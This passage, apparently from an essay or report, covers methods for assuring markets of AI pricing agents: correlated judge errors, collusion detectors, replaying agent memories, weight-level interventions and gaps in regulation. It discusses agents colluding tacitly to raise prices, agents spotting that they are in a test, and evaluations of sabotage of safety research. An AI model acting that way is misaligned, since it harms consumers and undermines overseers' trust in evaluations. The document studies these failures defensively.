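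Evidence from weights and evidence from simulations may also depend on the same judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators of that model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same is true of white-box work, which uses a model's internals. For Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator searched the descriptions of activations, and Claude grouped its findings before people reviewed them. If a Claude model also judged the market's runs, a blind spot common to the family could affect both kinds of evidence. Using a judge from another company and checking posted prices with a simple program would make the errors less alike.

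A tester can also design both the simulation test and the weight analysis to detect the wrong failure. For example, one who assumes that rising prices come from a conspiracy may write an oracle that searches messages for secret agreements, and train a probe on agents that have agreed to collude. Neither would detect four sellers that independently stop cutting prices.

### The advantages of agents over people

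Language-model agents are much easier to study than people. Baumann and Starnini point out that a researcher can describe a situation to an agent as often as needed, and change one detail while keeping the rest fixed. A person asked the same question 200 times would remember the earlier answers. People may also act differently in a laboratory, whereas an agent given exactly the same prompt responds with the same probabilities in a measurement and in a population.

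Testers can investigate a failure by returning the agents to an earlier state and running the simulation again, which nobody could do with the traders in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Suppose prices climb in run 212, starting on the ninth day. The tester restores every agent's memory to the evening of the eighth day and continues the run from there 200 times. If prices climb in 60 per cent of the continuations, the market was already in a dangerous state that evening. The tester can then delete one exchange from one seller's memory and run another 200 continuations. If the rate falls to 10 per cent, that exchange was an important part of the cause.

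A tester with access to the weights can instead leave the memory intact and suppress one part of the seller's internal response to it. If that also prevents the climb, the tester has learned something about how the exchange had its effect and can look for the same response in other situations. Simulations and evidence from weights work best together when the simulations locate a failure and examining the weights suggests where else it might occur.

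These methods work only for agents that the tester can copy. In a market with sellers from ten firms, the tester may be able to copy only one agent in ten. Exact repetition also requires an identical prompt, including any clues from which an agent could tell that it is in a test.

### What developers and institutes ask for

After its long-running model failed in new ways, OpenAI built evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. This resembles the staged release that Reid and colleagues recommend, with real use supplying cases for the next round of tests.

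Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI will work with the US Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities, and will support state laws until Congress acts. Thresholds based on what a single model can do would suit dangers such as cyberattacks, but they could easily miss a case like the headphone market, where ten modestly capable models might raise prices together without any of them crossing a threshold.

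Researchers mostly ask for better evidence. Rose and colleagues want developers to test collusion detectors on collusion that emerges on its own, as well as on collusion that someone has ordered. Mohsin and Rahman want every such detector to be tested on agents that refuse an instruction to collude, with scoring done before the outcome is known. UK AISI says its own work on Opus 5 covered few scenarios for sabotaging safety research and no other route to harm, and that it can't be confident good results will carry over to deployment.

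None of these proposals would make anyone responsible for a mix of agents from different companies. Developers can examine their own models' weights but don't know who will trade with whom. The marketplace's operator knows who the sellers are, but can't examine their models' weights. A regulator could require the operator to write the market's assurance case and the developers to supply the evidence from weights that it needs. The operator could then ask a developer a specific question, such as whether a seller's pricing changes when the model stops recognising a test, without receiving the weights.
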